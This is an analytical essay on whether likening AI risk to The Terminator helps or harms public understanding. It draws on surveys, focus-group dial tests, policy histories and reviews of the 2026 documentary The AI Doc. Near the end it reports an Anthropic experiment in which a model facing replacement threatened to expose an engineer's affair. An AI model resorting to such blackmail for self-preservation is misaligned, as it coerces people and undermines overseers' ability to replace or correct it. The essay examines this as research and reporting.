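Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI, mostly academics. In response to an optional question about the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies".

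Field published ten of the answers, and this is the only one that mentions films. In two others, respondents rejected "evil" or "rogue" AI as the main danger and pointed to unethical corporations or slow damage to society. Other respondents had the opposite complaint, that people rule out a catastrophe or assume they could turn off an AI that behaved badly. Field selected the ten answers and didn't count how many people gave each kind. So experts name film-like AI as a misconception, but the survey can't show that it is the leading one.

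The rest of the survey suggests that experts' knowledge of the subject is uneven. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

Field suggested that the public debate is full of "cartoonish versions" of the worry, such as *The Terminator*, while few people discuss the technical work. That is a plausible guess, but he didn't ask the experts what they had watched or where they had first heard of AI risk. Half of them agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some evidently held the idea without knowing its technical name. About one in ten of the people he emailed responded, and people interested in the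 subject were presumably more likely to reply.

### No, it isn't like that

In March 2021, Yglesias hosted Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, on the podcast *The Weeds*. He played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether that was for real. In the reply skluug quotes, Piper said she didn't think AI risk looked much like *The Terminator*, and that "crazy sci-fi" had damaged the work. People who imagined robots that come to loathe humanity and a lone time traveller who stops them would naturally find the subject ridiculous. She suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison, presumably because a company can do enormous harm in pursuit of profit without hating its customers.

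Dylan Matthews made a longer case in a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He based it on two scenarios from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Christiano thought failure would probably look different from the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

In his first scenario, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and the world slowly drifts away from what they really want. A police force that has to reduce reported crime, for example, could do it by making crimes harder to report. If far more capable systems worked on thousands of such targets, the measurements could keep improving until nobody was able to change course. This scenario is the best argument for rejecting the comparison, because picturing a Terminator wouldn't help anyone understand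 it, and a government watching for an attack would miss it.

The other scenario, in which AI systems seek influence, is less helpful to Matthews. When a commenter pointed out that Vox had taken "influence" to mean persuasion and overlooked military force, Christiano agreed, and added that this half of his story "really is more like Terminator".

### Yes, basically

skluug's 2022 post was a response to Piper. It reduces the worry to two statements: people may one day create AI that is more powerful than they are, and that AI may not share their goals. Both are plausible, which is why they make a good plot and also why they are frightening in real life. When people ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*, skluug argued, they aren't asking about time travel. They want to know whether machines might exterminate humanity. To someone who thinks this might happen, the honest answer is yes.

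According to skluug, denying the resemblance also confuses people. If a speaker says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes a machine that kills everyone to protect its goals, listeners wonder whether they have misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. Another problem with Piper's denial is that Skynet doesn't loathe anybody, at least in the dialogue. And people mostly find the plot silly because an AI exterminates humanity, so a speaker who believes in that danger can't avoid sounding silly by rejecting the comparison.

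The charge of dishonesty went too far. Whether one thing is "like" another depends on which features matter to the person asking, and Piper may sincerely have thought that her audience had the robots and the loathing in mind. skluug later conceded that calling the denial fundamentally dishonest had been too idealistic.

Other readers of the post objected that the comparison gives people the wrong idea of the danger. Gavin thought it teaches them that the danger comes from androids. Andre added that people might believe they could make AI safe by avoiding the mistakes in the films, or expect a war when there would be none. MakoYass complained that the films spend hours showing humans win physical fights against robots for every ten minutes they give to the real problem. skluug answered that nobody would be comfortable letting things get as far as fighting a robot army, so that image doesn't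 make the danger seem trivial. This answer addresses how worried people are, but not what they think would protect them.

Yglesias accepts the comparison and immediately narrows it. In Slow Boring he wrote a sample of small talk in which a stranger asks an AI safety researcher whether the job is about something like the Terminator. "Basically!" says the researcher, who is worried about the part where Skynet, which is supposed to protect the country from threats, decides that humanity is the threat, not about androids with shotguns. The researcher adds that blowing up one company wouldn't help, and recommends a book.

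This short speech names the film's error, as did the specific warnings that worked in the experiments on history films. Piper also named an error, so the two approaches are more similar than they sound. They differ in what a listener retains if the correction is forgotten first. Someone who heard "basically, but" might remember a dangerous machine like the one in the film, while someone who heard "no, because" might be left believing that the danger is ridiculous. None of the people in this dispute had run an experiment to find out which happens more often.

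Yglesias also thought the series was good on international politics. In the third film, it turns out that the heroes of the second only delayed Skynet by wrecking the laboratory. He found this realistic because competing armed forces will not stop their research after one act of sabotage.

Another of Yglesias's arguments is weaker. He took the annoyance of researchers who see no danger in AI as good evidence that those who do see one should embrace the films. But Yudkowsky and Javorsky are annoyed too, and they take the danger seriously. Yglesias was also unsure whether it matters if the general public understands AI risk.

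### Engineers and officials

A commenter called Mauricio gave skluug what may be the most practical reply. Much communication about AI risk happens before anyone has agreed to a serious discussion. Busy people decide in a few seconds whether an idea deserves their time, and they move on if it looks silly. Mauricio thought this applied especially to machine-learning engineers and people in government, whose jobs select for practical people and who were often sceptical already. A listener might also suspect that the speaker got the idea from a film, which is the dismissal argument applied to first impressions.

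skluug accepted that the comparison might put some audiences off and draw others in, and replied that the choice depends on how hard the problem is. If a few non-profits and university departments can make AI safe, then experts are the audience that matters. If it takes public money on the scale of the Apollo programme, voters have to care, and they won't care about something they can't picture. It is hard to imagine what an AI that resembled Philip Morris would do. On the other hand, as skluug admitted, public concern about climate change came after scientists had largely agreed about it, and AI experts hadn't.

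There is little evidence on how either audience reacts. Aryeh Englander, who had pitched AI risk to many people, reported that mentioning *The Terminator* rarely made the risk seem less plausible and tended to make it feel more real. This is one person's experience, mostly with people who listened politely.

Field tested written arguments on his experts by randomly giving each of them one of four texts, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a dramatic scenario set in the near future and, as a control, a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the texts were too small to mean much. Perhaps presentation matters less to experts than Mauricio feared. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Also, none of the texts was a comparison with a film.

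Speakers can adapt to their audience, saying "like Skynet" at a party but not in a ministry. A newspaper can't, because voters and officials read the same article with the same picture above it.

### Using a film's release

Some people have tried to make use of a film while it was being widely discussed. The LessWrong thread about *Transcendence* was largely a call to prepare for that discussion and to answer Erik Sofge's article in Popular Science. "Being smart doesn't guarantee malice", Sofge had written. He thought that only narcissistic humans would expect a clever machine to enslave anyone, and that machines would be the ultimate intellectuals, too busy with theory to bother with conquest.

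Sofge had a point about malice, but he then attributed another human trait to the machines, a professor's absent-mindedness, with no better justification. He also didn't consider that a machine absorbed in theory might seek more computers for that work.

One forum member proposed that MIRI choose a spokesperson who is comfortable on television, ask the producers for an early screening, and offer Wired magazine an exclusive story about the reaction. Another worried that MIRI would seem to be jumping on a bandwagon. Others replied that every politician and company employs people to do that, and that a journalist who calls for a comment won't wait while somebody writes one.

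Forum members also drafted a statement. The first version said the film was "trivializing what is actually a serious issue". Somebody suggested that this would make casual readers think MIRI took itself too seriously, and offered a friendlier version. It called the film entertaining and its story probably implausible, but said a runaway AI could plausibly occur in real life. The revision moved the statement from roughly Piper's position to roughly Yglesias's.

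The most prominent response came from Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, two weeks after *Transcendence* opened in America. They began their article with the film and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, though tempting, could be the worst mistake in history. They then discussed the research, without defending or correcting the film's plot.

This seems a sensible way to use a film, though four famous scientists could probably have published the article without one. The film's release gave them an occasion to write and gave their readers a point of reference. Whether the article changed anyone's mind is unknown. Tegmark had helped to found the Future of Life Institute that spring, so the article came from the same circle that soon began complaining about references to The Terminator.

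### The focus groups of 2026

One of skluug's readers suggested that people who care about AI risk test their messages on focus groups instead of guessing. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes how a research company did this four years later. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The company held sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and further sessions with a new script on 13 and 20 August.

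Both scripts argued for safety rules on AI. They began with problems people already knew, such as threats to jobs and harm to children, and then moved on to catastrophe. In July, listeners supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, but the script failed to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives. Engagious then made several changes.

| Part of the script | July | August |
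|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies | The story of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face |
| Science fiction | No open admission | An open admission that the risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood |
| Harm to users | AI makes people "dumber" | AI is "dehumanizing" |

The August script was much more persuasive. Most listeners hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They started mentioning films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thought this might be because the script had admitted the resemblance, which gave them something familiar to refer to.

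The admission should have helped if skluug is right and hurt if Piper is right. The test can't show who is right, because every group that heard the admission also heard about the attack. If the share of persuaded listeners rose by 20 percentage points, for example, the attack could have added all 20, the attack and the admission could each have added 10, or the attack could have added 30 while the admission took away 10.

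To separate the effect of the attack from that of the admission, Engagious would have needed to test four scripts on similar groups at the same time: one with only the attack, one with only the admission, one with both and one with neither. Comparing the script with both to the one with only the attack would have shown what the admission added once people knew about the attack.

Even in the first row of the table, Engagious changed two things at once. It added the attack and removed three technology executives, whom conservatives may have distrusted. Weeks also passed between the rounds, while AI was in the news. The company does not report scores or group sizes, and its purpose was to find a message that works.

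Engagious credits the attack for the improvement, and that is the more likely explanation. The July script had failed because catastrophe sounded like conjecture, and a real event addresses that problem directly. The admission might still have helped, because a speaker could say that the danger sounds like a film and then point out that it has just happened. If so, saying that a danger sounds like science fiction may help only when the speaker can then describe a real case, and may even backfire otherwise. Piper had no such case to offer when Yglesias asked her in 2021 whether *Terminator 2* was for real.

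## Whether inaccurate films have led to useful action

Two and a half years after Yglesias put that question to Piper, the president of the United States watched a film about a rogue AI and then signed an order on AI safety. Defenders of partly accurate films cite cases like this because a new law or programme is easier to point to than a shift in opinion. They tell similar stories about asteroids, computer security and the climate. In each case the film got a good deal wrong and something apparently useful happened around the same time, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the film.

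### A rogue AI at Camp David

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Reed said that "if he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government.

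Reed's remark was conditional on Biden not already being concerned about AI, but he had been concerned for months. His science advisory council had focused on AI at two meetings, and his Cabinet had discussed it at two more. He had questioned technology executives and civil society groups several times. Staff had shown him fake pictures of himself and his dog, and he had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. In June, the month before the film came out, he told a group of advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

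Two days after the signing, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* that the film had helped inspire the order. They also noted that the order had been months in the making and that it was unclear when Biden had seen the film. Anyone who read only the headline would have taken away a much stronger claim than Reed made.

The government would almost certainly have issued an order on AI without the film. Perhaps the film made Biden push harder for some part of it, but the reasons Boak and O'Brien report have little to do with the film's submarine attack. Biden gave priority to labelling AI-generated material because he worried about false images and about scammers calling older people and imitating their relatives' voices. The Entity does imitate a friend's voice to mislead the hero, so the film may have reinforced a worry Biden already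 had.

Whatever the film contributed didn't last long, because Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### Asteroids in date order

The asteroid story is more popular among people who work on catastrophic risks. The philosopher Toby Ord told it in episode #72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) "made quite a splash in the public consciousness", and that this coincided with political support for finding dangerous asteroids. skluug quoted him to argue that people worried about AI should make more use of fiction.

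The quotation omits the preceding sentence, in which Ord said that astronomers approached Congress and won support from both parties, and that the comet and the films came afterwards and helped to cement public interest. The dates mostly match his account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Luis and Walter Alvarez and colleagues propose that an impact from space killed the dinosaurs |
| 1990 | Congress asks NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids |
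| 1992 | NASA's study proposes an international search, the Spaceguard Survey |
| July 1994 | Fragments of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter |
| Summer 1994 | A House committee asks NASA to plan a ten-year catalogue of objects more than a kilometre across |
| March 1998 | Astronomers announce that an asteroid could pass very close to the Earth in 2028, then quickly rule out a collision |
| 8 May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens |
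| 21 May 1998 | NASA tells a House subcommittee that it aims to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids of that size within ten years |
| 1 July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens |

*Armageddon* opened about six weeks after NASA announced its goal, so its release could not have prompted it. *Deep Impact* opened 13 days before the announcement, but the goal closely follows what Congress had asked for four years earlier. The comet is a more likely cause than either film. It was a real event, and it left a mark in Jupiter's clouds that Ord put at about the size of the Earth.

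A film can have some effect before it opens, since studios advertise for months and politicians know it is coming. The two films may have made it easier to get a hearing in May 1998 or harder for NASA to let the goal slip later. But they don't seem to have led to much funding. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency spent only $4 million on the search in 2009, more than a decade after the films. The budget rose to $40 million over the following five years.

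The programme also differs from the films, both of which have astronauts fly to the object and try to blow it up. NASA spent its money on telescopes and orbit calculations, and by 2020, according to Ord, astronomers had found about 95% of the roughly 920 asteroids between one and ten kilometres across. The object in *Deep Impact* is a comet. Comets are harder to find and deflect than asteroids, and Ord thought astronomers still needed new ideas for dealing with them. If the films helped, they did so by getting people interested in the subject, while specialists worked out what to do.

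### The question Reagan asked

*WarGames* (1983) has a better claim to have changed policy. A teenager looking for new video games dials into a military computer that simulates nuclear war. He starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer, which doesn't distinguish the game from reality, nearly launches the missiles.

The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the influence of *WarGames* in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened in June 1983. A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really break into the military's computers like that. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision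 Directive 145, a national policy on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

Here the film came first, followed by the president's question and then the review, which fed into the directive. Biden's meetings on AI, by contrast, had begun before the film he watched reached cinemas.

But specialists had been worrying about computer security for years before 1983. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned in 1967 that people could break into computers that many users shared. Jimmy Carter issued a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, which Reagan's directive later replaced, and the Pentagon opened a computer security centre in 1981. In the summer of 1983, newspapers also reported that teenagers from Milwaukee had got into the computers of a nuclear weapons laboratory and a cancer hospital. Some policy would probably have followed without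 the film, but the film may well have brought it forward by getting the president to ask about the problem.

The screenwriters had consulted Ware, who told them the break-in was plausible, so the part of the film that led to action was one of its more accurate parts. The film's other warning, about letting a machine make decisions on nuclear war, is much closer to AI risk, but the directive didn't deal with it.

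The directive may not have been useful. It gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a large role in protecting civilian computers. Many members of Congress disliked this, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that gave most of the civilian work to a different agency.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

Each of these stories depends on what a few officials did. Researchers in several countries surveyed audiences of *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). In the film, global warming shuts down the ocean current that carries warm water into the North Atlantic, and a new ice age covers the northern hemisphere within days.

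*The Day After Tomorrow* is a good example of a partly accurate film. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) graded its claims, much as one could grade those of *The Terminator*. It rated as true the claim that people are changing the climate. The claim that warming might stop the North Atlantic current was disputed, but scientists couldn't rule it out. The ice age, the giant wave that drowns Manhattan and the storms that freeze people where they stand were all very improbable or false.

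Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, approached filmgoers in the foyer of a cinema in Norwich, England, within two weeks of the film's release. There, 301 people completed a questionnaire before the film and a nearly identical one straight after it. Reusswig and colleagues did the same in six German cities and matched the before-and-after answers of 1,118 people.

The American research instead used three national surveys, which Anthony Leiserowitz describes in an essay that shares the film's title, *The Day After Tomorrow*. The surveys took place one week before the film's release, three weeks after it and four months after it. Leiserowitz compared people who had seen the film with people who hadn't, and published the results as *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004).

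| | Norwich | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same viewers before and after | The same viewers before and after | Viewers and non-viewers |
| Concern | Rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | Danger to humanity unchanged; danger to Germany higher | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of non-viewers |
| Likelihood of climate change | Expectation of experiencing it in one's lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 to 8 | Share calling it "very probable" fell from 42% to 26% | Viewers more convinced that it was real |
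| Action | 44% said they would do more than they already did | 82% took the message to be "save the climate" | Viewers more willing to say they would change their behaviour |

In Norwich, about 26% of viewers became more concerned about climate change, 12% became less concerned, and the rest didn't change their answer. Viewers also became more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, two subjects the film doesn't deal with, but not significantly more worried about terrorism, AIDS or poverty. The film seems to have made people uneasier about the environment in general.

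Concern rose, but people's expectation of experiencing climate change fell. Someone at a discussion afterwards gave one likely reason, asking "how can you freeze the world in a day?" Reusswig and colleagues had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable, but 230 people moved from "very probable" to "rather probable" and only 63 moved the other way. The researchers suspected that viewers had expected slow warming, saw a sudden ice age, and let their doubts about the film spread to climate change itself. They called this explanation speculative, but it is close to Kawoomba's fear that the invented part would make the true part less believable.

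Neither European team had a comparison group that didn't see the film, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from answering the same questions twice. The missing group matters less than usual because people answered the two questionnaires a few hours apart, and anything other than the film is unlikely to have changed their minds much in that time.

In the United States, viewers were more convinced that climate change was real, which seems to contradict the European results, possibly because Americans started with more doubts. In the German sample, 91% thought climate change probable before the film began, so there was little room for that share to rise, whereas many Americans thought of it as a slow process that might be dangerous in the distant future. The same film could persuade doubters and make people who were already convinced less sure.

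The other possible reason is who went to see the film. Leiserowitz adjusted his results for political and demographic differences, but people who already worried about the climate may have been more likely to buy a ticket, just as technology enthusiasts may watch more science fiction. The two European surveys differ on how strong this effect might be. In Norwich, only 5% said they had come because of an interest in climate or environmental films, while in Germany 36% gave the climate as one of their reasons.

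One American result is more convincing because Leiserowitz predicted it. In his research proposal, listed in the grants database Grantome, he wrote that the film would lead people to think of climate change as abrupt instead of gradual. Viewers were more likely than others to believe that warming could shut down the current or bring on a new ice age. Only the first belief was defensible, but the film taught both, much as *The Core* taught a mix of defensible and indefensible beliefs about the Earth's magnetic field.

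The German viewers learned a similar mixture. When Reusswig and colleagues asked them for an example of something they had learned from the film, 19% of the answers were about ocean currents and 15% about cold or an ice age. The share who counted cold spells among the most dangerous results of climate change rose by about 20 percentage points. Slightly fewer people blamed humans alone for climate change, and slightly more blamed humans and nature together. Yet 22% of the examples were about preventing climate change. The film hardly mentions how anyone could do that, so viewers must have drawn on what they already knew.

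Most people didn't take the film literally. In Germany, 79% thought it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis, 10% called it pure fiction, and 11% thought it just showed what science had found. But knowing that the film exaggerated, like a general warning, wasn't enough to tell people which parts were true. A participant in one of the Norwich discussions complained of not knowing "exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had a stronger impact if that had been clear.

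### How long the concern lasted

A month after the survey, Lowe and colleagues held three discussions with 11 of the people from Norwich. Their sense of urgency had mostly gone. One participant said that the feelings fade as you get on with your life, and another expected to stop thinking about the subject until something else brought it up. Eleven volunteers are far too few to measure anything, but they were probably more interested in the environment than most people, and that makes the fading more believable. Leiserowitz ran his third survey to look for lasting effects, but he gives no results from it in his essay.

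Appel and Richter found that a story's influence on readers' beliefs grew over two weeks. If films work the same way, a film's errors could stay in viewers' memory after the concern that was supposed to make up for them has faded.

Viewers' intentions were stronger than their actions. Immediately after the film, only 4% of the Norwich viewers said there was no point in doing anything. But 15% wanted to act and didn't know enough about how. Under 3% said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government. A month later, one person was recycling more, although this does very little to protect an ocean current. Another said the film made you think you should do something but ended without telling you what.

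Campaigners tried to fill that gap. Parker (2004) reported for Voice of America that the film was "short on hard science" but that a broad coalition of environmental groups, scientists and political organisations was using it anyway. Environmental Defense Fund's *Summer Film Shows Difference Between Science Fiction & Science Fact* (2004) came out 16 days before the film. It called the film entertaining fiction and global warming a fact, and offered broadcasters a public service announcement. Yglesias later recommended roughly the same approach for *The Terminator*.

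Some viewers looked for more information. Leiserowitz and a colleague, Philip Solomon Hart, found that visits to six websites about global warming rose from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Two organisations waited until the release date to launch their pages about the film and missed the first week of extra interest. This is some of the best support for Kaj_Sotala's hope that a film will prompt people to read further. It also suggests that the forum members who wanted MIRI to prepare for *Transcendence* months ahead were right about the timing.

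The film also gave the press a reason to write about the climate. According to Reusswig and colleagues, it received more coverage in American media than the United Nations climate panel's 2001 report had. Big Think argued more broadly that political films mostly attract people who already agree with them, and have more influence through the news coverage they generate. *Fahrenheit 9/11*, a documentary attacking George W. Bush, for example, drew very few Republicans.

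None of this produced a climate law. In October 2003, seven months before the film, the US Senate voted 55 to 43 against a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. In June 2005 it voted 60 to 38 against a similar proposal. The 2005 proposal included new subsidies for nuclear power, which lost it some support, so the wider defeat doesn't show that the film did harm. But although about a tenth of Americans had seen the film and it measurably changed its viewers' opinions, that was not enough to overcome the ordinary obstacles to passing a law.

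### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

Ord mistakenly called *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* the first asteroid films. In *Meteor* (1979), Sean Connery tries to stop an asteroid with nuclear missiles. The film flopped, and Congress didn't ask NASA to look for asteroids for another 11 years. People don't cite *Meteor* as evidence that films fail to change policy, because few remember it.

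The same thing must happen with other dangers, so the remembered cases are a poor guide to the rest. Suppose film-makers release 40 films about various dangers, and in any year there is a one in ten chance that a government will do something notable about a given danger, with or without a film. About four of the films will open in the same year as a notable action purely by chance, and people will tell stories about those four and forget the other 36.

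*The China Syndrome*, about an accident at a nuclear power station, opened on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later, by coincidence, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The film became famous as a warning, but no one can separate its effect on public opinion from that of the real accident. A film and a policy can also have a common cause. The comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 put impacts in the news, which must have helped astronomers make their case to Congress and may have helped screenwriters sell scripts about comets.

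These cases can show that a film can help, but not how likely the next one is to do so. Estimating that would require listing every film about a danger, including the flops, and checking what happened after each one. The cases also provide little evidence about documentaries made to prompt action on AI, because those ask for something specific. The verdict on any of these documentaries also depends on which baseline is chosen.

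The cases suggest that attention is most useful when there is already something practical to ask for. NASA's search for asteroids was cheap, it used existing kinds of telescope, and astronomers had already written the plan. Ord said that once they have found an asteroid, it takes only high school physics to work out when it might hit. He thought supervolcanoes were a considerably greater threat to humanity, with about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. An enormous audience watched the Yellowstone supervolcano erupt in *2012* (2009), by the director of *The Day After Tomorrow*. But frightened viewers had nothing obvious to ask for, because no one has ever observed the signs that come before such an eruption and there is no accepted way to prevent one.

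Reagan's question also reached people who already had an answer. The viewers in Norwich, by contrast, worried about a problem with expensive remedies that depended mostly on governments.

AI risk looks more like the climate than like asteroids in this respect. When Wiblin and colleagues asked Ord whether other dangers could follow the asteroid example, he said he was "not that optimistic" and that the astronomers had been a bit lucky with the films and the comet. Biden's order shows the difficulty on a small scale. Officials worried about fake voices could propose labels. For something like the Entity, they could require companies to report test results, but nobody could have told them which test would prove a much more capable system safe.

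## Documentaries, videos and news items made to inform

People who want the public to understand AI risk can make a documentary, pay a popular YouTube channel to cover the subject, or write for a newspaper. None of these needs a robot, a villain or a last-minute rescue, so they should avoid the errors that fictional plots introduce. But their makers still have to hold an audience, fit the subject into the time or space available, and decide whom to believe.

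### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell and appears on screen as an anxious man about to become a father. They interviewed more than 40 people on camera. One producer said the film assumes "zero knowledge of the subject matter" (WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026), an Associated Press report).

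Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review* describes a first wave of experts who confirm Roher's worst fears and a second who promise so much that the future sounds like a utopia. Roher then learns that the hopes and the fears depend on the same abilities, since an AI that could cure cancer could also design a biological weapon. The pessimists include Yudkowsky, and the optimists include the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Roher also talks to critics of the industry's present conduct, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, and to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) lists military AI, the cost of the technology and its use of water and electricity among the many subjects the film rushes through.

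At the end of the film, experts suggest five things viewers can do, and an on-screen code links to a website. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit whose co-founders appear in the film, offers a discussion guide and a set of proposed laws and design standards, and invites people to join its "Human Movement". When the film reached Netflix, the organisation asked supporters to share it with five people and host a screening (Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026)). Norwich viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* who wanted to act but didn't know how would have welcomed such guidance. Still, asking people to join a movement is much vaguer than asking them to fund a telescope survey.

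Few people saw *The AI Doc* (2026) in cinemas. According to The Numbers, it played in 786 American cinemas and took $1,271,825 in two weeks. If a ticket cost $10 on average, that is about 127,000 people, whereas roughly a tenth of Americans had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*. Many more may have watched *The AI Doc* at home since April. The Center for Humane Technology wrote in September that "hundreds of millions of people can now see" it, but that is the number of people with access. Neither streaming figures nor a study of what viewers learned seems to be public.

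Reviews of the documentary also echo older films. ScreenAnarchy's critic mentioned Skynet when describing its section on military AI, and Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens by telling readers to prepare to bow down to their AI overlords.

### Too much balance, or the wrong kind

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, attacked the film in the Techdirt article *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. False balance means presenting two views as equally valid when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. She objected to the film putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, alongside Yudkowsky, whom she introduced as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction.

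She also complained that viewers don't learn enough about the people who frighten them. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Connor Leahy, another of the pessimists, has proposed a 20-year pause in AI development. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology comes across as between the two camps, although his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included coordinating messages about existential risk.

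Viewers would be better off knowing about the grant. The drastic proposals are less relevant than Weiss-Blatt suggests, because anyone who sincerely expected extinction would propose something drastic, whether or not the expectation was sound. Her main charge holds only if the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, and expert opinion is not. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. These are guesses about something that has never happened, but they make it hard to dismiss the danger as a fringe invention. They are also far below the near-certainty of the most pessimistic people in the film.

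The more likely distortion is that a film dominated by pessimists and optimists leaves out the many people in between. Weiss-Blatt quotes a reviewer who complained that both groups got so much time for their most extreme predictions that the first half of the film resembled "an overlong advertisement for the technology".

In *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise*, an article for The National Interest, Siskind and Gormely (2026) praised the film for much the same feature. They liked that it sets people such as Yudkowsky against people such as Sam Altman and doesn't settle the argument, and they thought it covered the whole debate "without oversimplifying it". Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. They recommended the film above all to congressional staff, because they think Congress has been too passive.

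The two verdicts partly reflect different uses. A film that shows who believes what is useful to somebody who has to deal with these people next month, but less useful to somebody who wants to know who is right. The New York Times found the film often interesting but in the end more confusing than clarifying, according to a summary of its review in the Greek magazine LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες*.

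When a film leaves viewers to decide for themselves, they may judge by the speakers' motives. Metro Weekly's reviewer thought the optimists sounded naive and the pessimists more realistic, considering who profits from AI and how much. That is a fair reason to discount what a company's boss says about its product, but not a reason to think extinction is more likely.

### Three disputed claims

Weiss-Blatt also accused the film of leaving three false or misleading claims unchallenged. The first concerns an experiment by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in which a model that faced replacement threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. Roher asks, "And nobody taught it to do that?" Jeffrey Ladish, the founder of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI can evade human control, answers that it "learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the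 model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before getting this result.

Anthropic's account supports part of each version. On its Alignment Science blog in 2026, Anthropic described the situations as fictional dilemmas and wrote that models from across the industry had sometimes responded to them in "egregiously misaligned" ways. The scene and the engineer were invented, but the company still regarded the behaviour as a real fault and concluded that its safety training had to improve. Like a crash test, an artificial scenario can show where a model is weak, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use.

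The words "on its own" are harder to defend, because the model apparently learned blackmail from things people had written, although no engineer set out to teach it. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the company didn't know at first where the behaviour came from, and suspected among other things that its own later training had accidentally encouraged it. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company eventually blamed internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The later training had neither worsened the problem nor fixed it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) adds that the researchers thought science fiction stories were the most likely source.

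If Anthropic is right, stories about hostile machines can influence AI models as well as audiences. Kawoomba's worry about "large net harm" concerned only what people would believe. But Anthropic is making an inference about its own product, and training data that covers a large part of the internet includes a great deal besides science fiction. It would be premature to attribute much more harm to *The Terminator* on this basis.

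The second claim comes from Leahy, who tells Roher that there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on AI development. Weiss-Blatt calls this false and lists laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and competition that already apply to AI. Her list mostly covers how companies use AI, while Leahy was talking about developing it, so she doesn't quite refute him. But a viewer who hears the line in passing will probably conclude that no laws apply to AI, which is wrong. The Associated Press repeated the comparison in its report on the film without mentioning that anyone disputes it.

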